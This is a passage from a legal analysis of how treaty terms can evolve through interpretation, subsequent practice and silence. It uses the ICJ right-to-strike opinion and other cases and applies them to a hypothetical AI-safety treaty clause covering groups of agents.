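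National courts have sometimes given old treaty terms a modern meaning and sometimes kept the original one. In 2009, New Zealand's Court of Appeal applied a modern meaning to "custody rights" in a 1980 child abduction convention, and one of its judges called revising the text among so many states "simply impracticable". The US Supreme Court held that "bodily injury" in a 1929 air travel convention still excluded purely mental harm, because most parties had always understood it that way.

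The defence based on purpose was the main ground for the decision in the 2005 Iron Rhine arbitration, which concerned a railway from Belgium to Germany across the Netherlands, governed by a treaty of 1839. The case involved new technical developments in running the line rather than the meaning of a generic term, but the tribunal still updated the treaty's rules so that the arrangement could keep working. State A would cite this case because an AI treaty also has to keep up with changing technology. However, the tribunal was preserving a right of passage that Belgium already had, while State A wants to extend a ban to machines it may never have covered.

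### Turtles, music and greenhouse gases

In 1998 the WTO Appellate Body considered a complaint by India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand about a US ban on shrimp from countries that had not adopted certain policies to protect sea turtles. The United States relied on a 1947 exception for conserving "exhaustible natural resources". Three of the complainants argued that this meant finite resources such as minerals. They said that animals are renewable because they reproduce, and that the drafters would have had no reason to include the word "exhaustible" if it described every natural resource.

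The Appellate Body found nothing in the text that limited the exception to minerals. Biologists had shown that a species can reproduce and still die out, so a resource can be both renewable and exhaustible. Interpreters had to read words more than fifty years old "in the light of contemporary concerns", and in 1994 WTO members had put sustainable development in the preamble to their founding agreement. The Appellate Body called the term "natural resources" "by definition, evolutionary", a phrase from the Namibia opinion, and noted that modern treaties used the term for living resources too. Turtles therefore qualified, but the United States still lost because it had applied the ban in a discriminatory way.

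Some of those modern treaties did not bind every state in the case. The United States, for example, had not signed the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. If a later convention on AI defined "system" to include groups of agents, State A could cite it as evidence of current usage even if State B had refused to join.

Thailand and other WTO members protested that the evolutionary approach conflicted with the Vienna Convention and intruded on members' right to interpret the rules, the trade bulletin SUNS (1998) reported. They had some reason to worry about the method, but the result did not depend on that method, because two earlier trade panels had already treated fish as exhaustible and the negotiating records did not show that anyone had meant to exclude living things.

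The Appellate Body applied the doctrine to digital technology in *China – Publications and Audiovisual Products* (2009). When China joined the WTO in 2001, it promised foreign companies access to "sound recording distribution services". It later barred them from distributing music over the internet, arguing that the promise covered only physical products, such as CDs. The Appellate Body replied that "sound recording" and "distribution" were generic enough that what they covered could change over time, and that members had made their commitments for an indefinite period. But here too the doctrine may have been unnecessary, because the panel that first heard the case found that people already knew about electronic distribution before China joined.

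The Appellate Body also reasoned that WTO members had made their commitments at different times. If the words of each commitment kept the meaning they had when it was made, identical words would bind different members to different things. That argument would be weaker for the model clause, because all the parties would share one definition with one date. It would be stronger if each party filed its own list of the systems it agreed to control.

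The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea barely needed evolutionary interpretation in May 2024, when it advised a group of small island states on what the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea requires governments to do about climate change. The convention obliges states to prevent, reduce and control "pollution of the marine environment", which it defines as "the introduction by man, directly or indirectly, of substances or energy" into the sea that causes or is likely to cause harm. The definition does not mention greenhouse gases, so the Tribunal checked its elements one by one. Carbon dioxide is a substance, and the sea becomes more acidic as it absorbs the gas. Greenhouse gases also trap heat, a form of energy, and much of that heat enters the sea. Both processes harm marine life, so the Tribunal concluded that greenhouse gas emissions from human activity are pollution.

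The 1982 drafters described causes and effects in general terms instead of listing pollutants, so later scientific findings could bring greenhouse gases within the definition without changing what the words meant. State A would especially want the phrase "directly or indirectly" in the model clause. If the clause covered any system "whose training or use, directly or indirectly, makes it capable" of mass death, State B would have very little left to argue.

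Harrison's *The International Court of Justice's Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* calls the Court's 2025 treatment of the 1.5°C goal an evolutionary interpretation. That label can mislead, because the Court relied on later decisions that all the parties had agreed to, whereas no such agreement existed in the turtle and music cases.

### Whether anyone really intended it

Critics object that the presumed intention is a fiction. Nobody who negotiated the 1858 treaty was thinking about tour boats and, as Guillaume points out, parties seldom state whether their terms may evolve. He also quotes the argument that law that did not yet exist could not have influenced the parties' intentions. A court that presumes an intention nobody had can present its own choice as the parties' choice. The losing state can hardly prove otherwise, because negotiators leave no record of questions that never occurred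 to them. A shared intention is even less plausible when a treaty has 120 parties.

The International Law Commission replies that "presumed intention" is the conclusion an interpreter reaches by applying Articles 31 and 32 to the text, its context, its purpose and the parties' later conduct, not a description of what the negotiators had in mind. On this view, states that choose a broad word for a permanent treaty have given objective evidence that they accept some change in the word's meaning, whatever their diplomats privately expected. A fixed meaning also requires a presumption, since nobody in 1858 decided to fix the meaning of "comercio".

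The reply shows that the method is not dishonest, but its results are still hard to predict because two careful courts could weigh the same evidence differently. A state whose obligations grow under a court's interpretation has no vote on it.

The objection would be somewhat weaker for an AI treaty, because negotiators in 2027 would expect new kinds of system to appear, and a court would not have to imagine that expectation. But State B could use the same fact to argue that negotiators who knew how quickly AI changes, and still wrote "whose training", presumably meant to set a limit.

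### The model clause, word by word

The presumption applies only to treaties of long duration. The MIRI draft would qualify, because it is meant to last until superintelligence is safe. A right to withdraw would probably not disqualify it, since WTO members can leave on six months' notice and the Appellate Body still treated their commitments as indefinite. A five-year treaty would be different, because the parties could update its wording at each renewal.

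"System" is a generic term. If engineers in 2027 used "AI system" mainly for one model and its software, but by 2032 also used it for a group of agents, State A could rely on the later usage. State B might argue that a group of agents is a new category that the parties never dealt with, like the economic zones in the 1989 arbitration. But developers were already running agents in groups in 2026, so that comparison is weak and State A would probably win on this word.

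"Training" is harder to extend because it names a particular process. State A could answer that training, like commerce, is "a class of activity", and this would help it with new ways of training. If future agents adjusted their own weights during use, engineers might well call that training, and the word could reasonably come to include it. State B's agents exchange messages and use a great deal of computing power, but their weights stay the same. Engineers already call this inference, as distinct from training. If a court treated inference as training, the phrase "whose training" would have almost no effect, a result the judges in the river case refused to accept.

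The meaning of "escaping human control" could change in a way that State A would not like. In 2027, people might think that an operator controls a group of agents only if the operator reviews what they do. If most operators merely sampled the logs by 2035, that might count as normal control, and a court using the 2035 meaning would find that fewer systems had escaped human control.

### A number or a closed list

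Suppose that the drafters had used the figure from the EU's AI Act instead:

> "Covered system" means any AI system whose training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

State A no longer has to prove that training caused the danger. Each of State B's 8,000 models used 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, far below the limit. But if "system" can mean a group of models, and the interpreter adds up the training compute of all its members, the total is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the treaty covers the test system. State B would again object that these were separate runs. Even so, State A's chances are better than under the original clause, since most of the case now depends on how the generic word "system" is interpreted.

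Evolutionary interpretation cannot change the number itself. A court could hardly read 10²⁵ FLOP as a lower figure on the ground that the treaty's purpose required it. A group of 2,000 of these agents would reach the limit without exceeding it, so the treaty would not cover them however dangerous they were. Run-time computing would not count. The gap in coverage would also widen every year. At the rate of progress Scher and colleagues cite, after three years a developer could match a model at the limit with about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

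A closed list would be even more rigid:

> "Covered system" means only (a) a single model whose training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP; (b) a model that its developers trained to design pathogens; or (c) a model that controls nuclear weapons.

State B wins easily under this version. Its models are too small for the first entry, and its developers did not train them for the purposes in the other two. The meaning of words within an entry could still change. "Pathogens" might come to include artificial organisms that nobody had made when states signed. But no entry mentions groups, and the word "only" prevents State A from treating the entries as examples of a wider category. If the drafters had written "includes" instead, State A could have argued, as defenders of the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty did, that the list merely illustrated a general idea.

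The parties would have to add a fourth entry to the closed list to cover the test system, either by amendment or through a body with the power to list new systems. State B would then have a strong reason to delay the decision, as the countries that mine chrysotile have delayed its listing since 2006.

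## Subsequent practice: how conduct and silence can change scope

Governments could also bring the test system under the treaty without amending it, by starting to treat groups of agents as covered systems. Such conduct is subsequent practice, which counts under Article 31(3)(b) of the Vienna Convention if it shows that the parties agree on what the treaty means. The best-known example comes from the UN Charter, which requires the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members for most Security Council decisions. This wording suggests that all five have to vote yes, but since its early years the Council has let decisions pass when a permanent member abstains. The International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971, although no amendment had changed the wording.

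Some governments fear that treaties will expand quietly in this way. They reason that a state ratifies a text as everyone understands it at the time, but later conduct, much of it by other states, can change what the text means. The state is then bound to something it never accepted, without being asked to ratify the treaty again. West Germany made a version of this argument about labour treaties in 1986. It said that fewer states would ratify them if experts could read new duties into them, because governments would be "unable to know in advance the interpretations which would be given". The Government of Japan (2024) quoted this passage to the International Court of Justice.

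Forty years after West Germany complained about the right to strike, a question about that right gave the Court its fullest opportunity to explain how conduct and silence can affect a treaty.

### How strikes came into Convention No. 87

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is a UN agency in which governments, employers and workers all vote. Its 1948 convention on freedom of association, Convention No. 87, has 158 parties and does not mention strikes. Article 3 gives workers' and employers' organisations the right "to organise their administration and activities and to formulate their programmes". Article 10 defines these organisations as ones that further and defend their members' interests.

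The ILO's supervisory bodies found a right to strike in these words gradually. In 1952 its Committee on Freedom of Association, considering a complaint about Jamaica, called the right an essential part of trade union rights but did not connect it to Convention No. 87. In 1959 the Committee of Experts saw "a possibility" that banning strikes might conflict with the convention. By 1973 it considered a general ban a considerable restriction on unions, and by 1983 it thought such a ban incompatible with the principles of freedom of association. In 1992 it concluded that Article 3 "includes recourse to strikes". Because the committee's position shifted in steps over 33 years, a government that wanted to object would have had trouble deciding when to do so.

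A few objected anyway. Switzerland said in 1973 that the convention did not cover strikes, and Japan recorded the same view in 2002. From 1989 the employers' representatives disputed the Committee of Experts' interpretation and its authority to give one, since the ILO's constitution refers questions of interpretation to the International Court of Justice. In 2012 they refused to discuss any case that involved the right to strike. The conference committee that examines breaches of labour treaties could not agree on a list of cases, so it examined none that year.

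Talks inside the ILO failed for 11 years, according to Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law*. In November 2023 its Governing Body voted to ask the Court whether Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike. The vote was 33 to 21 with 2 abstentions, according to CEBRI's *The Right to Strike*. Japan voted for the request even though it believed the answer was no. An earlier draft had also asked whether the Committee of Experts was competent to decide such a question, but the Governing Body dropped that question.

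### How the Court reached its answer

In *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), the International Court of Justice concluded on 21 May, by ten votes to four, that the convention protects the right to strike. The Court started with the text, reasoning that "activities" is a broad word and that unions organise strikes to defend their members' interests. The convention requires organisations to respect the law of the land and lets states decide how far to apply its protections to soldiers and police, but neither limit excludes strikes. The Court added that a subject left out of a treaty's text is excluded only if the text, context and purpose all point that way. Protecting strikes fits the convention's purpose because they are among the main tools unions use to improve working conditions.

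The Court then turned to practice. It held in paragraph 83 that the supervisory bodies' pronouncements are not in themselves subsequent practice under Article 31(3)(b). They can matter under that rule if they lead states to act in a way that establishes agreement, so the Court looked at how governments had reacted. A "significant majority" of the parties had accepted the supervisory bodies' reading, but others had challenged it, and four (Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland) opposed it before the Court. The Court concluded in paragraphs 85 to 89 that such open opposition prevents a finding that the parties agree, so decades of consistent expert opinion, backed by most governments, had not produced an authentic interpretation.

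National laws and judgments did not change this conclusion. Governments often treat strikes at home differently from how they describe them in Geneva. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87*, 131 countries restricted or prohibited strikes in 2025. But a government can restrict strikes and still accept that the right exists, so a court can learn little from such figures about what governments think the convention means.

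After considering two human rights treaties, the Court concluded under Article 31 that the convention protects the right to strike. It then checked this conclusion against supplementary means of interpretation under Article 32, where practice does not have to show that every party agrees. The majority's acceptance confirmed the conclusion and was "an element that must be taken into account" (para. 115). The supervisory bodies' views also confirmed it and could receive "great weight", a phrase the Court had used in 2010 about the UN's Human Rights Committee.

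The objectors had therefore blocked one line of reasoning, but the Court reached the same result by others. Formally, the majority's practice only confirmed that result. Its influence may have been greater, because ILO bodies had counted strikes as "activities" for decades by the time the judges interpreted the word in 2026. Even the Court's definition of a strike cites a compilation of decisions by the Committee on Freedom of Association.

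"Great weight" does not oblige the Court to agree. In 2021 it had to decide whether "national origin", in the convention against racial discrimination, included a person's current nationality. The committee that supervises the convention had taken the view that treating people differently because of their citizenship could count as racial discrimination. The Court considered that view but rejected it because the text and drafting history supported the opposite reading.

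### Four objectors and one silent state

The most disputed step concerned the two human rights treaties, which the Court considered under Article 31(3)(c) as relevant rules of international law. The 1966 covenant on economic, social and cultural rights expressly protects the right to strike. Its companion on civil and political rights protects freedom of association, and the Human Rights Committee has read a right to strike into it for more than 25 years. (In 1986 the same committee had decided the opposite in a Canadian case, as Japan pointed out.)

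Eight parties to Convention No. 87 had not joined the first covenant and seven had not joined the second. The Court held that this did not matter if the covenants expressed a "common understanding" among the parties to Convention No. 87, and that very wide membership could indicate one. It then examined the four states that had joined neither covenant. Kiribati had changed its strike law after the Committee of Experts asked it to. Comoros and Cuba had told ILO bodies that their laws recognised strikes or did not forbid them. The Court found no sign that Saint Lucia, a party since 1980, had ever objected to the supervisory bodies' reading. It concluded that all four states understood the convention to protect strikes.

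This is hard to reconcile with the Court's earlier finding about practice. Opposition from four governments was enough to show that the parties did not agree, yet a few pages later the Court used the covenants to help establish a common understanding on the same question. It explained that Costa Rica and Switzerland had accepted the covenant's clause on strikes without reservation, and that Japan and Bangladesh had not rejected the right as such. This shows that the four accept a right to strike, but not that they accept that Convention No. 87 protects it, which was the only question before the Court. Japan, whose own constitution protects strikes, had stressed that difference.

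The four dissenting judges, Peter Tomka, Ronny Abraham, Xue Hanqin and Mahmoud Hmoud, did not think that words such as "activities" and "programmes" required the majority's reading. They also pointed out that the covenants are separate treaties that do not bind every party to Convention No. 87. The economic covenant lists the right to strike separately from the right to form unions, which suggests that the right to form unions does not automatically include the right to strike. Tomka thought the convention protected only the "formation, autonomy and internal administration" of organisations, according to UN News (2026). Xue called the opinion "an exercise of human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation".

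Tomka also had a good argument from the drafting history. In 1948 the ILO's staff reported that several governments had emphasised, "justifiably it would appear", that the proposed convention did not concern the right to strike. The majority called the record inconclusive because governments had mostly been answering a narrower question about public officials. That describes the answers fairly, but the staff's sentence was about the convention as a whole.

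Lawyers also disagree about how the opinion affects the supervisory bodies' authority. Vogt, writing from the workers' side in *The ICJ Upholds a Right to Strike under Convention No. 87*, welcomes it as "a powerful endorsement" of the bodies' competence to interpret. Tomka complained that the majority had, in effect, answered the question that the Governing Body dropped. Völkerrechtsblog's *Workers of the World, Unite… and Strike?* (2026) explains that Judge Dalveer Bhandari, who voted with the majority, would have given the bodies only "due weight" because they lack the judicial character of human rights committees. The opinion does not define the limits of the right to strike, so the supervisory bodies will probably keep working them out case by case.

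State B should expect similar reasoning. If it joined a second treaty requiring safety tests for groups of AI agents, a court might find a common understanding that "system" includes groups, despite State B's objections under the first treaty.

### What the quiet-expansion argument gets right

The argument assumes that the parties shared a fixed understanding when they ratified. Nobody can show what the drafters of Convention No. 87 agreed about strikes in general. Many states also joined later, when the supervisory bodies' views were public. Kiribati ratified in 2000, eight years after the Committee of Experts had stated that Article 3 covered strikes, so it had little ground to claim surprise. A state that joined in the early 1950s could do so more reasonably. But even an early party accepts a treaty together with the rules for interpreting it. Under those rules, later practice can affect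 how a treaty is read and, in some treaties, the meaning of generic terms can evolve.

Under Conclusion 7 of the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions, subsequent agreements and practice may narrow or widen the range of possible interpretations of a treaty. The Commission presumes that parties who act together under a treaty intend to interpret it, not amend it. It adds that the possibility of amending a treaty through practice "has not been generally recognized".

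The presumption helps State A, since a court will tend to treat other governments' reports on agent groups as evidence of what "system" means. The refusal to recognise amendment by practice helps State B on "training", because an interpretation must still be a possible meaning of the words.

Alvarez Jimenez observes in *The international law gaze* that the International Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights have virtually accepted that practice can amend a treaty, while the WTO's Appellate Body has rejected the idea. In the San Juan River case, the International Court of Justice said that practice can lead to "a departure from the original intent" if the parties tacitly agree. The European Convention on Human Rights originally allowed the death penalty. In 2010, the European court found strong signs that member states had amended that provision by signing a protocol against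 executions and ending them in practice, although a few states had not completed the formal steps.

Practice can shrink a treaty as well as expand it. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that old treaties against poisonous weapons did not prohibit nuclear weapons, which kill partly through radiation. It reached this conclusion in part because the parties had never treated those treaties as covering nuclear weapons. Suppose every party that runs large groups of agents leaves them out of its reports for several years and nobody protests. State B could then argue that the parties have agreed that groups are not systems. In a treaty meant to prevent mass death, such a contraction would be at least as worrying as an expansion.

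The claim that no new ratification follows is true, and it may be the argument's strongest point. Under Conclusion 5, any conduct by a state in applying the treaty can count as practice, including conduct by officials far below ministerial level. Alvarez Jimenez notes that junior officials' conduct must be unequivocal, and that their government must have had reason to know of it and have failed to contradict it. A civil servant who files the same form each year could meet both conditions without any member of parliament hearing about it. Private companies' conduct does not count by itself, so a developer does not create practice for its government by publishing details of its agents.

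### When silence counts as acceptance

Whether a state "never accepted" the new meaning depends mostly on how one treats silence. Conclusion 10 requires a common understanding that the parties "are aware of and accept". Not every party has to act, because silence can amount to acceptance "when the circumstances call for some reaction". A state's silence can therefore count as acceptance only if the state knows what the others are doing and a reasonable government in its position would respond.

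A state can lose territory by staying silent, as a dispute between Thailand and Cambodia shows. In 1904 France, which then ruled Cambodia, agreed with Siam (now Thailand) that part of their frontier would follow a watershed. French officers drew a map that put the temple of Preah Vihear on the Cambodian side, although Thailand later argued that the watershed put it on the Thai side. Siam received the map in 1908 and did not object for decades, even though a map that assigns a state's territory to its neighbour plainly calls for a reaction. In 1962 the International Court of Justice held that Siam had accepted the map, and awarded the temple to Cambodia.

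It is much less clear that committee reports about labour law call for a response. The Committee of Experts publishes comments on many countries every year, and a small government cannot be expected to answer every sentence it disagrees with. The International Law Commission recognised this in Conclusion 13, which concerns expert treaty bodies such as the Human Rights Committee. Under that conclusion, a party's silence "shall not be presumed" to be practice accepting an expert body's interpretation. The body's views may still prompt governments to act or reach an agreement, and that conduct can count in interpreting the treaty.

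Conclusion 13 did not help Saint Lucia, for two technical reasons. It covers only experts who serve in a personal capacity under a treaty and are not an organ of an international organisation, but the ILO's committees belong to the ILO. It also deals with silence as practice under Article 31(3)(b), while the Court used Saint Lucia's silence under Article 31(3)(c). The reason for caution about silence applies equally under both provisions, so the Court's reliance on Saint Lucia's silence looks like a weakness in the opinion.

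Tomka objected that inaction was "repeatedly elevated into affirmative consent", as Völkerrechtsblog's *(Un)Common Understandings* (2026) reports. Georg Nolte, who had led the International Law Commission's work on subsequent practice before he became a judge, voted with the majority but questioned whether silence was enough without some positive sign of agreement. He would have considered the covenants under Article 32, where less depends on consent. *(Un)Common Understandings* defends the treatment of Saint Lucia, arguing that the opposite view would make it a passive bystander to its own treaties. But it criticises the Court for offering no theory of when silence amounts to consent.

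A state that objects is in a much better position than one that stays silent. The right to strike opinion confirms that a minority can prevent practice from establishing an authentic interpretation, even after most parties have accepted that interpretation. But an objector cannot stop a court from reading the text against it. If Japan was wrong about the word "activities", then on the Court's view the convention had protected strikes since 1948, and Japan had accepted that protection when it ratified. Proponents of the quiet-expansion argument call such a result a new obligation, while the Court considers it the correct reading of an old one. Practice cannot settle this disagreement, because the dispute is about what the text meant from the beginning.

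### Five years of reporting forms

Suppose the treaty with the model clause requires its 120 parties to report their covered systems every year. In the first year, the secretariat adds a line for groups of cooperating agents to the reporting form, under the heading "Covered systems". By the fifth year, 85 parties are reporting such groups. Another 30 have none and leave the line blank. The remaining five, including State B, run such groups but do not report them.

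The secretariat added the new line, so, like the ILO committees' reports, it does not count as the parties' practice. The 85 sets of completed forms do count, because each comes from a government carrying out a duty under the treaty. Under Conclusion 9, they carry more weight if they are clear, specific and repeated.

How much a government's report proves could depend on the heading it appears under. A government that reports a group of systems under "Covered systems" has apparently classified them as covered. The same figures would prove very little under "Other information (optional)", because voluntary conduct is not practice in applying the treaty. Many countries, for example, give refugee-like protection to people who fall outside the refugee convention without believing that the convention requires it. Judge Gerald Fitzmaurice made a similar point in 1962 about UN contributions, writing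 that it was "hardly possible" to infer from payment alone that members always admitted a legal duty to pay.

The longer State B stays silent, the greater its risk. In the first two years, a blank line on the form might mean that State B has no agents, has not noticed the change or disagrees with it. In the third year, State A writes to State B, describes the agents and asks why they are missing from the form. That letter calls for a reaction. If State B and the other four governments still say nothing by the fifth year, State A can argue that all 120 parties have accepted that "system" includes groups. State B might answer that refusing to report was itself disagreement. That would be reasonable if everyone knew about the agents, but State B could hardly rely on a refusal it had kept secret.

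The 30 blank forms from states without agents are another difficulty for State A. Those governments have had no reason to take a position. A court that followed the reasoning about Saint Lucia might treat their failure to object as acceptance of the new line. A more cautious court would find that they had expressed no view and look for some other sign of agreement.

If State B objects in the first year, no agreement can arise under Article 31(3)(b) while it maintains the objection. A short letter is enough, although it may draw attention to the agents. The 85 governments' reports then count only as supplementary means of interpretation under Article 32, but they could still support State A's reading of "system". That reading could therefore prevail even if State B objects for five years.

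State B would have a stronger case on the phrase "whose training makes it capable", because supplementary practice could not override the phrase if a court found that it clearly excluded dangers that arise only at run time. But by reporting groups as covered systems, the 85 governments have implied that they think the whole definition is met. State B's letter should therefore reject their reading of "training" as well as "system". Otherwise State A may claim that State B disputed their reading of "system" but accepted their reading of "training".

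If State B reports under protest, it fills in the new line and adds a note saying the treaty does not require this. Under Conclusion 6, parties who merely agree on a practical arrangement have not taken a position on what the treaty means. State A would learn how many agents State B runs without State B giving up its legal argument. This is probably the most useful course while the danger is uncertain, but it does not allow anyone to order the agents switched off.

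The worst course for State B would be to report the agents for three years without comment and object in the fourth, when other governments start to discuss a ban. State A would produce the three signed forms. State B could say that a junior official filled them in without legal advice, but its ministers could have corrected them each year and did not.

State B would replace its agents many times in five years, but the practice could outlast them because reports about "groups of cooperating agents" would remain relevant to later groups. State B has enough lawyers to notice the new line and object in the first year, while a small country with two officials handling all its technology treaties might not notice it until the fifth.

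## National consent and clauses that limit expansion

A government can accept a wider reading of a treaty abroad but be unable to apply it at home. Its parliament approved a particular text, perhaps many years earlier, and national judges may have to decide which later developments that approval covers. Governments that worry about this can write limits on expansion into the treaty before they join it.

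### Methyl bromide in an American court

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting. Developed countries had to stop producing and consuming it by 2005, except for amounts that the parties "decide to permit" for uses they agree are critical.

The United States asked for about 10,000 tonnes, for sixteen uses. The parties deadlocked over such requests in November 2003, but at a special meeting in March 2004 they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes. Up to 7,659 tonnes could come from new production, and the rest had to come from stocks. The parties had also required countries to permit new production only if their stocks were insufficient, and only after they had taken all feasible steps to reduce their use.

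The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then authorised the full 7,659 tonnes without first subtracting the stocks. It would not disclose the size of the national stockpile, although the evidence suggested that it was at least as large as the whole American allowance. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the agency. The group's expert expected the new production to cause more than ten deaths and 2,000 cases of skin cancer.

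The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the group in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Cir. 2006), treating the parties' decisions as political commitments that American judges cannot enforce. If the decisions were law, the judges reasoned, then Congress had either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed diplomats to amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. They read the statute in a way that avoided deciding whether the Constitution permits either. As an example, they imagined a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel, after which the countries' representatives agree to cap motorway speeds at 45 miles per hour. The judges believed nobody would think that this agreement had changed American law.

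The ruling is narrower than it sounds because the Protocol did not address the conditions in dispute. The court therefore held that the decisions "fill in treaty gaps" rather than interpret the treaty. In a separate opinion, Judge Harry Edwards considered this the most important point. If a conference decided that "system" includes groups of agents, it would be explaining a word already in the treaty, so an American judge could at least use the decision as an aid to interpretation. But if it decided that groups count only above 1,000 agents, it would be adding a number that isn't in the treaty, and the judge could disregard it.

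The court also did not settle what the United States owed other countries. In Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a lawyer who had served on the US delegation in 2003 and 2004 could not recall anyone suggesting that the parties' decisions had no legal force at all. Such a decision might bind the United States internationally even if no American court would enforce it. If State B had the same law, a company could lawfully keep running its agents there while State B breached the treaty.

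Legislation can narrow this gap. For domestic purposes, Congress had defined the Protocol to include later "adjustments", which the parties can make without formal amendment or new ratification, but both sides in the case agreed that the methyl bromide decisions were not adjustments. A legislature could provide that new listings under an AI treaty take effect at home, though in the United States this would make the constitutional question harder to avoid. For methyl bromide, however, Congress told the EPA to follow a phase-out no stricter than the Protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998, so a later, tighter schedule would not have applied automatically.

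### NATO's new tasks and the German parliament

A dispute in Germany concerned whether a government can help develop a treaty without going back to parliament. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 mainly commits its members to collective defence. In April 1999, NATO's leaders approved a new Strategic Concept, which added military "crisis response operations" that do not depend on an attack on a member. The German government agreed to it without seeking formal consent from the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. The PDS, a left-wing party, argued that the leaders had in effect amended the treaty and that the Bundestag should have voted.

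Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2001) rejected the claim. It first asked whether the allies had amended the treaty, openly or by implication. If nothing shows that the governments meant to amend it, an implied amendment requires a sufficiently clear inconsistency with the existing text, and the judges found none. The Strategic Concept had no ratification clause and consisted mostly of general descriptions and statements of intent.

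A development that does not amend the treaty needs no new vote in parliament, but it must stay within the "integration programme" that parliament accepted when it approved the treaty. The government exceeds that programme only if the development "infringes essential structural decisions of the system of treaties". The German constitution also requires the alliance to continue serving peace. The court found that the Strategic Concept met both conditions.

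This test gives a government wide discretion, far more than the US Senate's 1988 condition, which ties the president to the understanding that both shared at the time of consent. The German judges themselves called crisis response an "important expansion of NATO's tasks" that the treaty had not implied. They did not need to decide whether the Strategic Concept was an authentic interpretation or contributed to practice under Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention, because neither would have required parliament's consent. Sauer (2002), in *Die NATO und das Verfassungsrecht*, regretted that the court had missed a chance to strengthen parliament's role in developing treaties. The Federal Constitutional Court (2007) later rejected a similar challenge to the use of German forces in Afghanistan.

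The court accepted that executives could gradually change a treaty's content this way, but said the Bundestag had other means of control, including the budget and a vote on every deployment of German troops. A parliament might have no comparable vote under an AI treaty, because once its government had accepted that the treaty covered groups of agents, officials might be able to switch them off by administrative order alone.

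If State B had Germany's constitution, its government could probably accept a broad reading of "system" without a new vote, because the word is open-ended and the treaty's structure would not change. Accepting that run-time computing counts as training would be riskier, because it would contradict the text much more clearly, and the German court identifies an implied amendment by its clear contradiction of the text.

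### Committees that can bind

The North Atlantic Treaty has no body that issues binding interpretations. Under CETA, the trade agreement between Canada and the European Union, a Joint Committee of representatives from both sides can adopt interpretations that bind the tribunals hearing investors' claims.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2016) refused to stop the country from signing CETA, but it attached conditions. One was that the EU governments must agree unanimously on a common position before any CETA committee takes a decision. *Only a Brief Pause for Breath*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), points out that this effectively gave every member state a veto. In 2022 the court still thought it might be doubtful whether the Joint Committee's decisions had enough democratic legitimacy, but it let the agreement continue to apply provisionally.

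Ireland's Supreme Court considered the same committee in 2022, after Patrick Costello, a member of parliament, challenged the country's plan to ratify CETA. According to *Constitutional Identity, Legal Autonomy, and Sovereignty* (Doyle, 2023), a majority rejected the argument that the committee's binding interpretations infringed democracy and sovereignty. But the court blocked ratification by four votes to three because Irish courts would have to enforce the tribunals' awards almost automatically. Judge Charleton was more critical of the committee, writing in his opinion (available on BAILII) that its interpretations would become binding "by no democratic process in which the Irish people participate".

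A national veto would probably ease such concerns, but it would also make the treaty harder to extend.

### The two kinds of error

A rule about scope can mistakenly exclude a dangerous system or include a harmless one. A clause that makes the first error less likely usually makes the second more likely.

Suppose wrongly including a harmless system does 1 unit of harm and wrongly leaving out a dangerous one does 1,000. If the probability that a system is dangerous is *p*, leaving it out has an expected harm of 1,000*p* and including it has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Including it is better whenever *p* is more than 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. But at that threshold, about 999 of every 1,000 systems that the treaty stopped would be harmless, and governments would see the cancelled projects but not the disasters that had been prevented.

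A state that tires of false alarms can withdraw, and the treaty then covers none of that state's systems. A rule that looks best for each case may therefore be worse when states can withdraw.

### Writing the limits down

The most direct limit is to reserve interpretation to the parties as a whole.

> Only the conference of the parties, deciding by consensus, may adopt an interpretation of this Agreement.

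State B would object to State A's proposal and keep running its agents under its own reading. The more likely error is therefore leaving out a dangerous system. The same clause would stop a majority from declaring groups of agents exempt, but this protects State A less than it seems to, because each government in that majority could act on its own narrow reading. Countries that lead in AI and parliaments that distrust committees would favour the clause. The drafters should state whether a court may still interpret the treaty in a dispute, since the word "adopt" leaves that unclear.

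A window for objections reverses the effect of silence.

> A decision to list a kind of system takes effect after six months for every party that has not rejected it in writing.

The World Health Organization's *WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2025) allows this procedure for technical annexes. Ordinary amendments take much longer. If consensus fails, three-quarters of the parties voting can adopt an amendment, but it takes effect only after two-thirds of all parties have accepted it, and it binds only the parties that have accepted it.

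The United States used a similar window in 2025, when a new government rejected amendments that its predecessor's diplomats had accepted. The WHO's members had adopted these amendments to their binding health regulations by consensus in 2024, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). The second Trump administration rejected them on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline given in *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), published by the US health department (HHS). In a joint statement, HHS and the State Department objected that the wording was "vague and broad" and threatened national sovereignty. The amendments would otherwise have bound the United States even after it left the WHO. It left in January 2026, according to HHS's *Termination of U.S. Membership in the World Health Organization* (2026).

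State B would reject a listing of agent groups, while most other parties would do nothing and become bound. The clause would therefore tend to exempt a dangerous system in the state that most wanted to keep it. It could also cover harmless systems in countries whose officials missed the deadline. Governments with plenty of lawyers would like the clause, as would parliaments that want time to debate. State A might accept it if it hoped that other countries' example would put pressure on State B.

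Where waiting is the main danger, the treaty can act first and ask for approval later.

> The Director-General may list a system as covered for ninety days. The listing then lapses unless the conference confirms it, and the Director-General may not renew it on the same evidence.

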